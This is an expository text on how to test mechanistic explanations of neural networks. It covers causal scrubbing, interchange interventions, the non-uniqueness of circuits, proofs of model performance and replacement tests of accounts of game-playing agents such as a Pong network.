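Scrubbing compares the network's behavior before and after replacements that should be harmless if the account is right. It doesn't check whether other changes have the effects the account predicts. An account that treats everything as important permits no replacements, so it always gets a perfect score.

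### A test on parentheses

Chan and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. On random strings, the intact network is right 99.99 per cent of the time. From earlier work, the researchers believed that it makes two checks. The first is whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds. The second is whether, at every point when reading from the right, there have been at least as many closing parentheses as opening ones. They believed that three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the string, combine the results.

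The loss in the table is the usual training penalty, which is large when a network confidently gives a wrong answer. Recovery is 1 minus the rise in loss divided by the loss when the labels are shuffled.

| What the account specifies | Loss | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing scrubbed | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Which heads deliver which check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also how the network counts | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
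| Also how it checks the order | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both of these details | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Labels shuffled | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The third and fourth rows each add one detail to the second. A more specific account permits more replacements, so each inaccuracy has more chances to do harm.

A recovery of 72 per cent is easy to overrate, because the network is very confident and shuffling the labels therefore produces an enormous loss to compare against. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so someone who ignored the string and always gave a 26 per cent chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, less than half that of the scrubbed network. The accuracy of 82 per cent gives a better idea, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 per cent of the time. The account captures part of what the network computes but misses a good deal.

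Small differences between scores were also hard to interpret. The first version of the account, in which the heads only compared the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, recovered 88 per cent. The researchers already believed from their earlier work that the heads also check the first parenthesis, and adding this condition raised the score to 93 per cent. They note that the first score alone would not have made it clear that the account needed improving. In another comparison, replacing the output of the head that supposedly does the counting with its output on a random string lowered recovery only from 88 to 84 per cent.

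Scrubbing doesn't clearly penalize an account for naming a feature that correlates with the true one. Suppose a Pong network follows the ball, but the account names the opponent's height instead. The replacement frames would then show the opponent at the same height as in the original frame. In ordinary play the ball would be at nearly the same height too, so the false account would survive almost every replacement. To expose the error, the frames would have to come from games in which someone has broken the link between the two heights.

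Scrubbing is harder to apply to numbers such as heights, because few frames may share exactly the same arrival height, and scrubbing can't test an account when no suitable replacement exists. Chan and colleagues also had to handle a number, the proportion of opening parentheses. They wrote a formula for how the head should represent it, then split the head's output into the part the formula predicts and a remainder. When they replaced the remainder with one from a random string, the loss barely changed (0.53 instead of 0.55). In Pong, the same method would test the claim that an activation of 40 means height 40 and that any deviation is noise.

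*Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research's main post about the method, says that the test can accept an account that is importantly false or incomplete. It proposes having an adversary try to add details to the account that change the scrubbed network's behaviour as much as possible. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. The group gave up interpretability work some months after these experiments. Shlegeris thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy size. The lack of faithful explanations is not a flaw in the test, which showed that the group's own explanations were less complete than they had thought.

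### Accounts that are right some of the time

An IIA of 70 per cent could mean that the account is exactly right in 70 per cent of situations and irrelevant in the others, or that it is a rough approximation everywhere. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) proposes a way to distinguish the two cases.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then used distributed alignment search to test several accounts of the computation at each of its twelve layers. In the early layers, the three numbers were still separate. In the last layer, only the total was left. In between, an account in which the network adds the first two numbers and then the third fit better than accounts with other orders, but not perfectly. Only an account in which the network adds all three numbers in a single step scored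 perfectly in every layer. The researchers call it the trivial model because it doesn't describe how the network gets to the total.

They therefore allowed different accounts for different inputs. The procedure first tests each account on swaps between all pairs of inputs. For each account, it then collects the inputs that pass most often, adding more as long as the accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest collection to the corresponding account and repeats with the remaining inputs. Inputs that no account can handle go to the trivial model. The researchers score the result on its accuracy and its strength, meaning the share of inputs that have a non-trivial account.

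In a second task, GPT-2 small worked out the truth value of 64 short logical expressions. When the required accuracy was 100 per cent, no single account covered more than half of the inputs. Combining two accounts raised the coverage to 75 per cent, and another combination reached 88 per cent. When the required accuracy was 80 per cent, every account covered all 64 inputs on its own. Reporting only the 80 per cent result would hide that each single account is exactly right for at most half of the inputs.

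The same pair of scores could apply to an account of a Pong agent. If the agent predicts the ball's arrival height only after the last bounce and otherwise keeps level with the ball, neither the intercept account nor the ball-following account would fit every state, but a combination of the two could fit perfectly. The procedure is less suited to an agent that blends the predicted height and the ball's current height in every state. Neither account would then be exactly right anywhere, so the candidates would have to include the blend.

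The method also sorts inputs by how well the swaps worked on them, so it produces a list of inputs, which may not amount to a rule. A complete list is possible for 64 expressions, but Pong has far too many states. To predict new states, an account has to include a condition such as "after the last bounce". Researchers would need to find that condition and then test it on states not used in the sorting.

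### Tests on agents that play games

None of the studies of game-playing agents discussed so far tested a complete account in any of these ways. The maze experiment by Mini and colleagues came close, because overwriting the cheese channels with activations from another maze is an interchange intervention. But they measured whether the agent's action changed, not whether it changed to the action an account had predicted, so their results can't be used to calculate an account's accuracy.

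Taufeeque and colleagues' account of the Sokoban network is much more detailed, and they predicted the effects of particular changes. For a full test, they would have to write the account as equations that give the strength of every route at every square after each pass, and then compare it with the network on many swaps. Causal scrubbing would also take a lot of computation, because it handles each part of the account once for every path from that part to the output, and the number of paths grows very quickly in a network that runs three layers three times per move and remembers its activations.

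The swaps would take little computing, because the standard Pong network has no memory and computes each action in a single pass, and the intercept account has only two quantities between the pixels and the logits. They would first require frames in which the ball's height, its arrival height and the opponent's height vary independently, and a trained network in which to look for these quantities.

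## Whether only one account can be the right one

Even if an account of a Pong agent predicted every move and passed every swap test, someone could object that a different account would have passed too. If that happens often, we can't tell from the tests which computation the network performs. Exhaustive counts in tiny networks and a mathematical proof both support the objection.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

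In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues chose networks small enough to let them list candidate explanations and check each one. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation has to state which simpler logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network combines, and which units act as those gates.

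They first tried every subset of the network's units and connections and found 85 circuits that gave the right answers on their own. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates, consistent with the activations, and found 536 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from the algorithm, taking two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searching for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed, in a total of 159 placements.

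Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

XOR has only four inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a label has to fit only four cases. An account of Pong has to fit a vast number of combinations of ball and paddle positions, which should eliminate many more candidates. The counts fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, though only up to four gates. They also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. A richer task probably reduces the number of explanations, but these results don't suggest that it leaves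 only one.

Some of these explanations are compatible. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked language models two-step riddles, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. Overwriting 12 neurons with their activations from the first step, a question about the film's main character, changed the answer to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 for each riddle. Among the riddles where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. An explanation that names only one of these subsets is true but incomplete. Not all competing explanations can be reconciled this way, because Méloux and colleagues also found two different algorithms that passed the tests in the same network.

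### How a flexible alignment fits any account

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An account describes a network if there is an alignment under which every swap between real inputs has the same result in both.
2. An alignment may first re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates, using any function that can be undone. The definition doesn't require the function to be simple.
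3. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce exactly the same activations.
4. From every layer, the network can still reach every output, given suitable activations.
5. There are countably many possible inputs, and the network has enough units to give each quantity in the account a place in the right order.
6. The account and the network give the same output on every ordinary input.

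It follows that some alignment makes the account pass every swap.

In Pong, such an alignment could divide a layer's new coordinates into a slot, which supposedly holds the arrival height, and the rest. Because the change of coordinates loses no information, the slot and the rest can each contain enough to identify the whole picture. A swap joins the slot from the source picture to the rest from the base picture. No real picture produces that combination, so the function can translate it into any activations, including some that produce the action the account predicts. The function is in effect a huge lookup table with an entry for every pair of pictures, filled in to match the account's predictions.

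The third premise is doubtful for a Pong network, which reduces 28,224 input numbers to 512 and replaces negative sums with zero. If a layer discards a quantity, no function of that layer's output can recover it. In the invented circuit, for example, even the most flexible alignment could not recover the number of steps until the ball arrives, because the channels don't encode the ball's speed.

The sixth premise rules out more accounts. The intercept and ball-following accounts predict different actions for rising balls, so they can't both match the same agent in every state. But if researchers test only flat shots with the opponent level with the ball, where the simple rules all give the same action, a flexible alignment could make all of those rules pass.

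Sutter and colleagues also trained such alignments, using the matching-pairs task from the previous section and a network with three layers of 16 units. When the alignment could only rotate the activations, accounts that check one or both pairs first fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. When the alignment was itself a small reversible neural network, the same accounts fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The most flexible alignments exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on a network that still had its random starting weights. On language models with random weights, they reached 100 per cent when the task was to name the person who receives a gift.

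A random language model can't do this task, so the alignment must have supplied the ability. One easy safeguard is to include pairs in which the base and the source are the same sentence. On these pairs the random model would give its own poor answers, however flexible the alignment, which would lower the score.

### The rock that plays Pong

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this proof to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) criticized the idea that a physical system runs a program whenever we can pair its states with the program's states in the right order. On that definition, nearly anything runs nearly any program. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states. If we label the first three "ball seen", "arrival height computed" and "paddle up", the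 rock counts as having run part of a program that plays Pong.

David Chalmers replied that the system must have parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state and affect one another as the program requires. The rock fails this test because it has no part that corresponds to the arrival height and that, if changed, would change the paddle's move.

Interchange interventions check for this kind of dependence, which is why Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new proof as an even stronger triviality argument than the old ones. They accept that if any alignment is allowed, the network implements all those accounts, in the sense that someone could control it through them. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do in cases nobody has observed, or after more training, and an alignment foreign to how the system works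 is unlikely to help with either.

This position is reasonable, but it makes "the network implements this account" a weak claim. What matters then is mainly how well the account predicts new cases, which we can check, at least for a Pong agent.

### Simple alignments can mislead too

The most common reply is to allow only simple alignments, such as rotations or other linear maps. Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so a quantity stored along a direction is easy for later layers to use. Sutter and colleagues followed a language model through training and found that the accuracy of linear alignments rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while a flexible alignment was nearly perfect before training began. They still say they can't justify the restriction in principle, and they cite networks that store some information non-linearly.

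Linear alignments can also connect things that the network keeps apart. Suppose one layer of an intercept agent has an arrival unit, with value a, and an idle unit that holds the opponent's height q and has no effect on the logits. We re-express the two numbers as q and a − q, which is a linear change that is easy to undo. Then we swap only the first number, q, from another picture. Undoing the change gives a new arrival height:

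a′ = q_source + (a_base − q_base)

For a flat shot with the ball and the opponent both at 60, the part in brackets is 0. If the opponent is at 40 in the source picture, the arrival unit becomes 40, and an agent with its paddle at 50 switches from down to up. The opponent-following account predicts this switch, and it would pass every such swap on flat shots even though the agent ignores the opponent.

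An alignment can join a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) names this effect in its title and proves that linear maps permit it under fairly mild conditions, and that rotations permit it under stricter ones.

They also found a plausible example in a language model that adds two-digit numbers. The account has a variable for carrying the one, so copying its value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not find this variable reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. Removing the two directions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The model therefore seems to add without them, although other parts may have compensated.

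In Pong, moving the opponent on the screen refutes the false account, because the idle unit changes and the agent's action doesn't. Choosing different coordinates can't make the account correct, because this test changes only the picture.

### New cases and fixed weights

A second reply is to require an account to work on inputs that weren't used to fit the alignment. When Sutter and colleagues tested their gift-giving alignment on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low, as we would expect of a lookup table with no entries for the new pairs. But flexible alignments did work on new examples of the same kind as the old ones, so the test inputs have to differ systematically from the training inputs. In Pong, researchers could fit the alignment on flat shots and test it on steep ones, or on games where the opponent moves at random.

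Another option is to derive the account from the weights, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for parts of the Sokoban network. The weights are fixed before anyone proposes an alignment, so they limit what an account can claim. For example, the weights of the invented Pong circuit rule out a step that first computes the time.

Reading a network's weights can still produce an account that is only partly right. Two earlier studies had claimed to understand networks trained on group composition, a family of mathematical operations that includes addition on a clock face. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that both left out much of the internal structure. The paper tests its own fuller account by using it to prove that a network must reach a certain level of performance. This worked for a large fraction of the networks, and many of those where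 it failed did not fit the account. The test is demanding because an account that misdescribes the weights will usually not support such a proof.

### Two descriptions, both true

Some accounts differ only in their level of detail. Consider networks that add on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms for this task. Both place each number a at a point on a circle,

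(cos(w·a), sin(w·a))

where w sets the spacing. The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points, which adds their angles. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the average lies in.

The two algorithms can behave differently. On a 12-hour clock, 3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre, which isn't in any one slice. A Pizza network with only one circle could not add them, but a Clock network could. Real networks use several circles with different spacings, so when one circle fails on a pair of numbers, another can still work.

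*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network also fit the same, more abstract description. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups single out one. This is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. However, only the more detailed descriptions predict which sums are hard for each kind of network.

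Other differences have no consequences. The invented arrival unit could hold twice the arrival height if its weights to the logits were half as large, or the account could include an extra quantity that nothing else depends on. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, changes like these always give another equally faithful circuit, and no experiment on the agent's play would distinguish the circuits.

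### Two formulas for the arrival height

The arrival height in Pong has at least two natural formulas:

time first: n = (140 − x) / v_x, then h = y + n · v_y

slope first: s = v_y / v_x, then h = y + s · (140 − x)

They are algebraically equal, so they predict the same action in every state, but a swap has a different effect in each. The table starts from the usual ball at (100, 60) with velocity (+4, −2).

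| Swap into the usual state | Arrival height, time first | Arrival height, slope first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| n or s from a ball at x = 60 with velocity (+4, −2) | 20 (n becomes 20) | 40 (s stays −0.5) |
| n or s from a ball at x = 100 with velocity (+4, +2) | 40 (n stays 10) | 80 (s becomes +0.5) |

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with loops and one without, whose outputs at a given delay are statistically identical. No number of input-output trials at that delay could distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. This is an extreme case, but trained networks with the same behavior can also differ internally. Of 30 networks that performed a simple counting task perfectly, ten carried the key variable in two units, nineteen in three and one in four.

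The order of addition is a similar choice, since (X + Y) + Z and X + (Y + Z) give the same total. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the first order fitted GPT-2 small better because the model reads from left to right and hasn't seen Z when it processes Y.

Which arrival formula the network uses makes no difference in ordinary play, but it could matter a great deal if the game changes, because networks that learned equivalent formulas can fail in different situations. At 4 units per step, a ball takes at most 30 steps to cross the court. Suppose a time-first network has a unit for n that never learned to go above 30, and a slower ball at (40, 80) with velocity (+2, −1) needs 50 steps. The time-first network uses n = 30 and predicts that the ball will arrive at 50. A slope-first network, with s = −0.5, correctly predicts 30. If the paddle is at 40, the first agent moves down and the second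 moves up.

### Ball in some states, opponent in others

Suppose one agent copies the opponent's height while the ball is in the far half of the court (x below 80) and follows the ball's height in the near half. Another agent always aims halfway between the two heights. In ordinary play the ball and the opponent are almost level, so both agents move in nearly the same way.

Raising the opponent by 20 changes the first agent's logit difference between down and up by 4 when the ball is far away and by 0 when it is near. It changes the second agent's by 2 wherever the ball is. If the ball is far away half the time and near the other half, the average effect is 2 for both agents, so researchers have to look at the effect state by state to tell the agents apart.

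The two agents play differently if the opponent freezes. The usual rising ball leaves the opponent's side at height 100 and arrives at 40. With 15 steps to go, the first agent stops copying the frozen paddle at 100 and starts following the ball. If its paddle moves 4 units per step, it reaches 40 just in time. The second agent ends up at 70 and misses.

The condition for switching has to be fixed in advance, because someone who chooses the rule afterwards can explain either action. For example, the claim that the agent's paddle follows the opponent's only when the ball's x-coordinate is below 80 is wrong if the paddle still follows the opponent's when the ball is at 90.

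## Checking an account over whole games

Most of the experiments so far test one decision at a time. The experimenter records states from an agent's games, changes a quantity, and compares the next action with the account's prediction. In a real game, each action also affects the next state, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. If the account is used to play and its move differs from the network's, the paddle ends up somewhere else, and the game may then reach positions that never occur in the network's own games.

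Suppose a good Pong network always keeps its paddle within 20 units of the height where the ball will arrive. Recordings of its games fit an account in which the paddle moves toward that height from any distance, but they fit equally well an account in which it does so only within 20 units and otherwise stays still. If a slip leaves the paddle 50 units away, the two accounts imply different moves, and the recordings can't show which is right. The same problem arises in altered games, such as the one with the frozen opponent, because they also produce states that are missing from the recordings.

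### How small disagreements add up

If an account picks the network's action in 99 per cent of decisions, and the disagreements are independent of each other, the chance of 100 decisions without a disagreement is about 37 per cent (0.99^100). At 15 decisions a second, that is less than 7 seconds of play. The chance of a full minute without a disagreement is about 1 in 8,500. To make that chance even, the account would need to agree with the network 99.92 per cent of the time.

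Disagreements between the account and the agent come in clusters, because neighbouring frames look alike and an account that is wrong in one is often wrong in the next. The stretches without disagreement are therefore longer than if the same number occurred independently.

The agent's random choices also complicate the count. In one state, the invented intercept agent goes up, stays or goes down with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. An exact copy drawing its own random numbers would choose the same action less than half the time in that state. Researchers therefore need to compare the probabilities, or make both agents draw with the same random number.

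The number of decisions to check depends on how close the true agreement is to the claimed figure. He and colleagues derive a lower limit on the average number of trials that any valid test needs:

trials ≥ log(1/α) / D

Here α is the accepted risk of making a false claim, and D is the average information one trial gives for distinguishing the true situation from the nearest one in which the claim is false. For the claim "agreement is above 99 per cent" and a risk of 5 per cent, the formula gives about 445 decisions if the true agreement is 99.9 per cent, and about 13,800 if it is 99.2 per cent. Both figures assume independent trials, so the states should come from many different rallies.

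### When the loss grows with the square of the length

The field of imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations, met this problem early. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors can compound until the total loss grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

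J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the states the expert visits. To apply this to an account, we treat the network as the expert and the account as the learner, so ε is how often their actions differ on recordings of the network's games.

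The bound grows with the square of the episode length because a longer episode has more chances for a first mistake and more steps for that mistake to spoil. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that never recovers loses all the remaining T − t + 1 steps. With ε at 0.001, the expected loss is 4.9 steps in an episode of 100 and 18.8 in an episode of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. With ε at 0.01 and 100 steps, T²ε is 100, which is the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an account with 99 per cent agreement over 100 decisions.

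This is a worst case. Some tasks reach it, but others are much kinder. Ross and colleagues also prove a second bound,

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where ε is now the disagreement in the states that the learner itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover from mistakes, u stays small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. In Pong, a wrong move early in the ball's flight leaves time to correct it, and even a missed ball costs one point before play restarts. In Sokoban, one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The same 99 per cent agreement is therefore much more worrying in a Sokoban account than in a Pong account.

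Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the lost reward often need not grow with the square of the episode length, even when the learner sees only recordings of the expert. Their result requires a deterministic expert, a learner that uses the same rule at every step, and training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises confident errors heavily. Under these conditions, the lost reward grows linearly with episode length if every step can carry a reward, and does not grow if the total reward has a fixed range. In tests on the Atari game BeamRider and a simulated walking robot, the gap between learner and expert did not grow with episode length.

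But Foster and colleagues assume that the expert's rule is among the candidates the learner can choose from. When we check a written account of a network, that assumption is what we are testing. They also show that the quadratic dependence on game length can return when rewards can come at every step and the expert samples its actions, as a standard Pong agent does.

### Letting the account play

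The direct check is to remove the network and let the account play in its place. A careful version of this replacement test could go as follows:

1. Save the emulator's state at the start of many rallies, some from ordinary games and some from altered ones.
2. From each saved state, let the network play the rally several times, and then let the account do the same.
3. In every state that either of them reaches, compute both sets of action probabilities and compare them.
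4. Compare the scores, and compare which balls each one misses.

The third step borrows from DAgger, Ross and colleagues' training method. In DAgger, the learner plays, the expert labels the states the learner reaches, and the labelled states are added to the training data to make the learner a better copy of the expert. Someone verifying an account, however, has to keep it fixed during the test and use fresh rallies after any revision.

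The fourth step compares which balls the network and the account miss, which the score does not record. Suppose each misses 50 of the same 1,000 balls. If the misses were unrelated, only two or three would be the same. If the account describes the network's computation, many more should be the same, but not all 50, because the network's random choices make it miss different balls when it replays the same rally. A fair standard for the account is therefore the overlap between two runs of the network.

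A faithful account has to lose where the network loses. Most Pong agents that won easily against the normal opponent lost heavily once the opponent froze. This change would hardly affect a rule that moves the paddle to intercept the ball. If the rule kept winning, it would be a wrong description of the network, even though it played better.

### A decision tree with a perfect score

Matching scores are weak evidence for an account because quite different computations can earn the same score. The clearest cases come from policy distillation, in which researchers train a simpler model to imitate a network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses a method called VIPER to produce decision trees. The network plays first, and a standard algorithm fits a tree to its choices. In each later round, the latest tree plays, the network labels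 the states it reaches with the actions the network would choose, and the algorithm fits a new tree to all the data so far. States where a wrong action could lose a lot of reward count for more in the fitting. After 80 rounds, the researchers keep the best tree.

On Atari Pong, the deep Q-network and a tree with 769 nodes both averaged 21.0, the highest possible margin. The network took pixels as input, while the tree took the position and velocity of the ball and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk of its own paddle. The tree's inputs did not include the opponent, so it could not follow the opponent's paddle even if the network did. The scores of later deep Q-networks collapsed when the opponent froze. Nobody ran that test on this network, and its score of 21 does not rule out that it relied on the opponent's paddle.

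*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that nobody can work through a deep VIPER tree in their head, so the tree doesn't explain much to people either.

Bastani and colleagues also show that counting how often a copy chooses the expert's action can rank two copies in the wrong order. In their example, an expert walks left along a corridor and turns down at one spot to collect a reward of T. A policy that always walks left agrees with the expert everywhere except at that spot, but earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, yet collects a reward just short of T at the other end. A replacement test should therefore report actions and scores separately, and list the states where the actions differ.

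A network and its copy can differ so rarely that ordinary play doesn't reveal it. Bastani and colleagues built a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent and the paddle at the bottom. The network and its copy, a decision tree with 31 nodes, both kept the ball in play for the full 250 steps in all 50 test games. The researchers then tried to prove that the tree never loses. Both the ball's motion and the tree's choices are linear within each region of states, so the claim can be written as a long list of inequalities, and a program called Z3 can search for a state that violates them.

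Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss. The original network did not fail there, although it may fail elsewhere. Either adding one node to the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle fixed the problem, and Z3 then proved in under 5 seconds that each repaired version never loses. The proof applies only to the tree in the toy game. The researchers could not attempt it for Atari Pong because they had no equations for how that game moves from one state to the next.

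### The same neurons, a much lower score

An ablation study can also produce the same result in two settings even when the agent plays well in only one of them. Norton trained three Breakout agents on frozen random image layers without sticky actions, then tested them with and without sticky actions over 100 games each. The spread in the table measures how many independent directions the second layer's activations vary in.

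| Agent | Score without sticky actions | Score with sticky actions | Spread without | Spread with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 5 | 221 | 130 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Seed 10 | 350.6 | 25.6 | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| Seed 0 | 302.8 | 26.1 | 11.6 | 9.9 |

The average number of active neurons in the first trained layer was 22.0 without sticky actions and 21.7 with them, and no agent's count changed by more than 4. Setting those neurons to zero ruined play in both settings. Identifying the active neurons and showing that they were necessary would therefore have given the same result for one agent when it scored 350 and when it scored 26.

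Norton concludes that the representation is stable and the policy that reads from it is fragile. The claim about the representation goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the count of active neurons depends only on their average activations. The same neuron could be active in both settings while responding to different things. The claim about the policy is well supported, because the weights were identical in both tests and only the states had changed.

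Three other frozen agents, trained with sticky actions phased in, scored 49, 63 and 53 in games with sticky actions and had 17, 25 and 19 active neurons. Norton's frozen agents with about 20 active neurons therefore scored anywhere from 26 to 351.

An account of the seed 10 agent would have to predict this collapse. An account in which the agent tracks the ball and moves under it would probably still play well when the game repeated a quarter of its moves, so the replacement test would show that it was wrong. An account that replays learned responses to familiar pictures might fail at about the same point as the network, and that would be much stronger evidence for it than a match at 350.

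### What a proof would add

Any test that samples games can miss a state where the account is wrong. A proof covers every state in a stated set, as the Z3 proof did for the toy tree. Running a neural network on every input would also give a proof, but there are usually too many inputs, and the list of results wouldn't explain how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using an explanation to shorten the proof. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to guarantee its accuracy with far less computation.

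The researchers trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. From the weights of one network, the researchers derived a simple account of how it works. It attends much more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and copies the number it attends to. They turned this account into 102 proof strategies of different lengths, each of which uses the weights to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

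| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it runs all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The division of the network into three separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also, how attention depends on the size of a number | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also, simple approximations of two weight matrices | about 2 million | 61.0% |
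| The same approximations, with a cruder limit on their errors | about 4 million | 0.0003% |

The guarantees weaken because the proof must assume the worst about everything the account leaves out. In what Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, each unexplained part is given whatever value would do the most harm, instead of the usual zero or average. Suppose ten units in a Pong network each deviate from the account by up to 1. If the deviations are unrelated, they will usually add up to about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10. When the researchers approximated three matrices that their network multiplies together, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They knew of no short explanation for why the errors cancel, so their proof could not rely on the cancellation.

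This makes a loose bound hard to interpret, because the account may be wrong, or it may be right and the leftover noise may have no simple description. Gross and colleagues have some evidence that bounds track faithfulness. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention depended more purely on the size of the numbers, although in the clearest group this explained only about 41 per cent of the variation.

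Later work has used this idea to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's accuracy by how tight the bound is and its simplicity by how efficient the proof is. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, described earlier, used the idea to compare rival explanations, and its own explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than the earlier ones.

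People had to write all these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sets out a procedure that would build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers at once. The error passes from layer to layer like this:

error after layer l ≤ K · (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l

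K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 1, the limit on the total error after ten layers is 1,023. For the small language models in the study, the bounds for a whole model were too loose to guarantee anything, but the bounds for single layers were informative.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound the largest gap between one layer of a language model and the sparse network that replaces it, over a region of inputs that includes rewordings of a sentence. In GPT-2 the gap grows in later layers. Looseness in the proof doesn't fully explain this, because adversarial attacks also found larger gaps there. Retraining one sparse network with the verifier in mind cut the proven bound by about 90 per cent, but such verifiers do not yet scale to a full model.

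None of these proofs is about a network that plays a game, where errors would compound over time as well as over layers. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent allows errors in 4.7 per cent of decisions. At that error rate, Ross and Bagnell's bound is useless after 22 steps, because T²ε exceeds T. A useful proof about a Pong agent would probably have to follow the example of the toy game and show that the paddle reaches every ball in time, which requires equations for the game as well as for the network.

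### Agents with memory

The standard Pong network has no memory. In an agent that has one, the same picture can lead to different actions, so an account must describe what the memory holds and how each step changes it. Small errors in its predicted memory can build up even if every action it has predicted so far is correct. If each step shrinks the old error by a tenth and adds a new error of 1, the total levels off at 10. If each step instead enlarges the old error by a tenth before adding 1, the total is nearly 100 after 25 steps.

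An account that includes memory needs two replacement tests. In the first, the researcher resets the account's memory to match the network's before every decision, which checks each update separately. In the second, the account keeps its own memory for the whole game. An account that passes only the first test has roughly the right update rule, but its errors accumulate over the game.

Agents with memory also tend to play games in which it is harder to tell from the score what they are doing. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) argues for studying such agents the way neuroscientists study animals. In its main experiment, as summarized by Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), the agent lives on a 96 by 96 grid, sees only its surroundings, and has to find food and water while avoiding predators. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and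 slowly refill. After each death, the agent starts again on a new map.

The reward curves showed that the agent had learned to survive, but not how. Dividing its long paths into segments showed that it first loops out from its starting point and back, each time in a new direction, and later travels mostly straight between patches it has already found. The reward did not specify this behavior. A statistical model of its choices showed that it prefers patches it visited recently and patches that yielded more food in the past. In a replacement test, an account that survived equally long by wandering at random would match the agent's score but reproduce neither its pattern of movement nor its preferences among patches.

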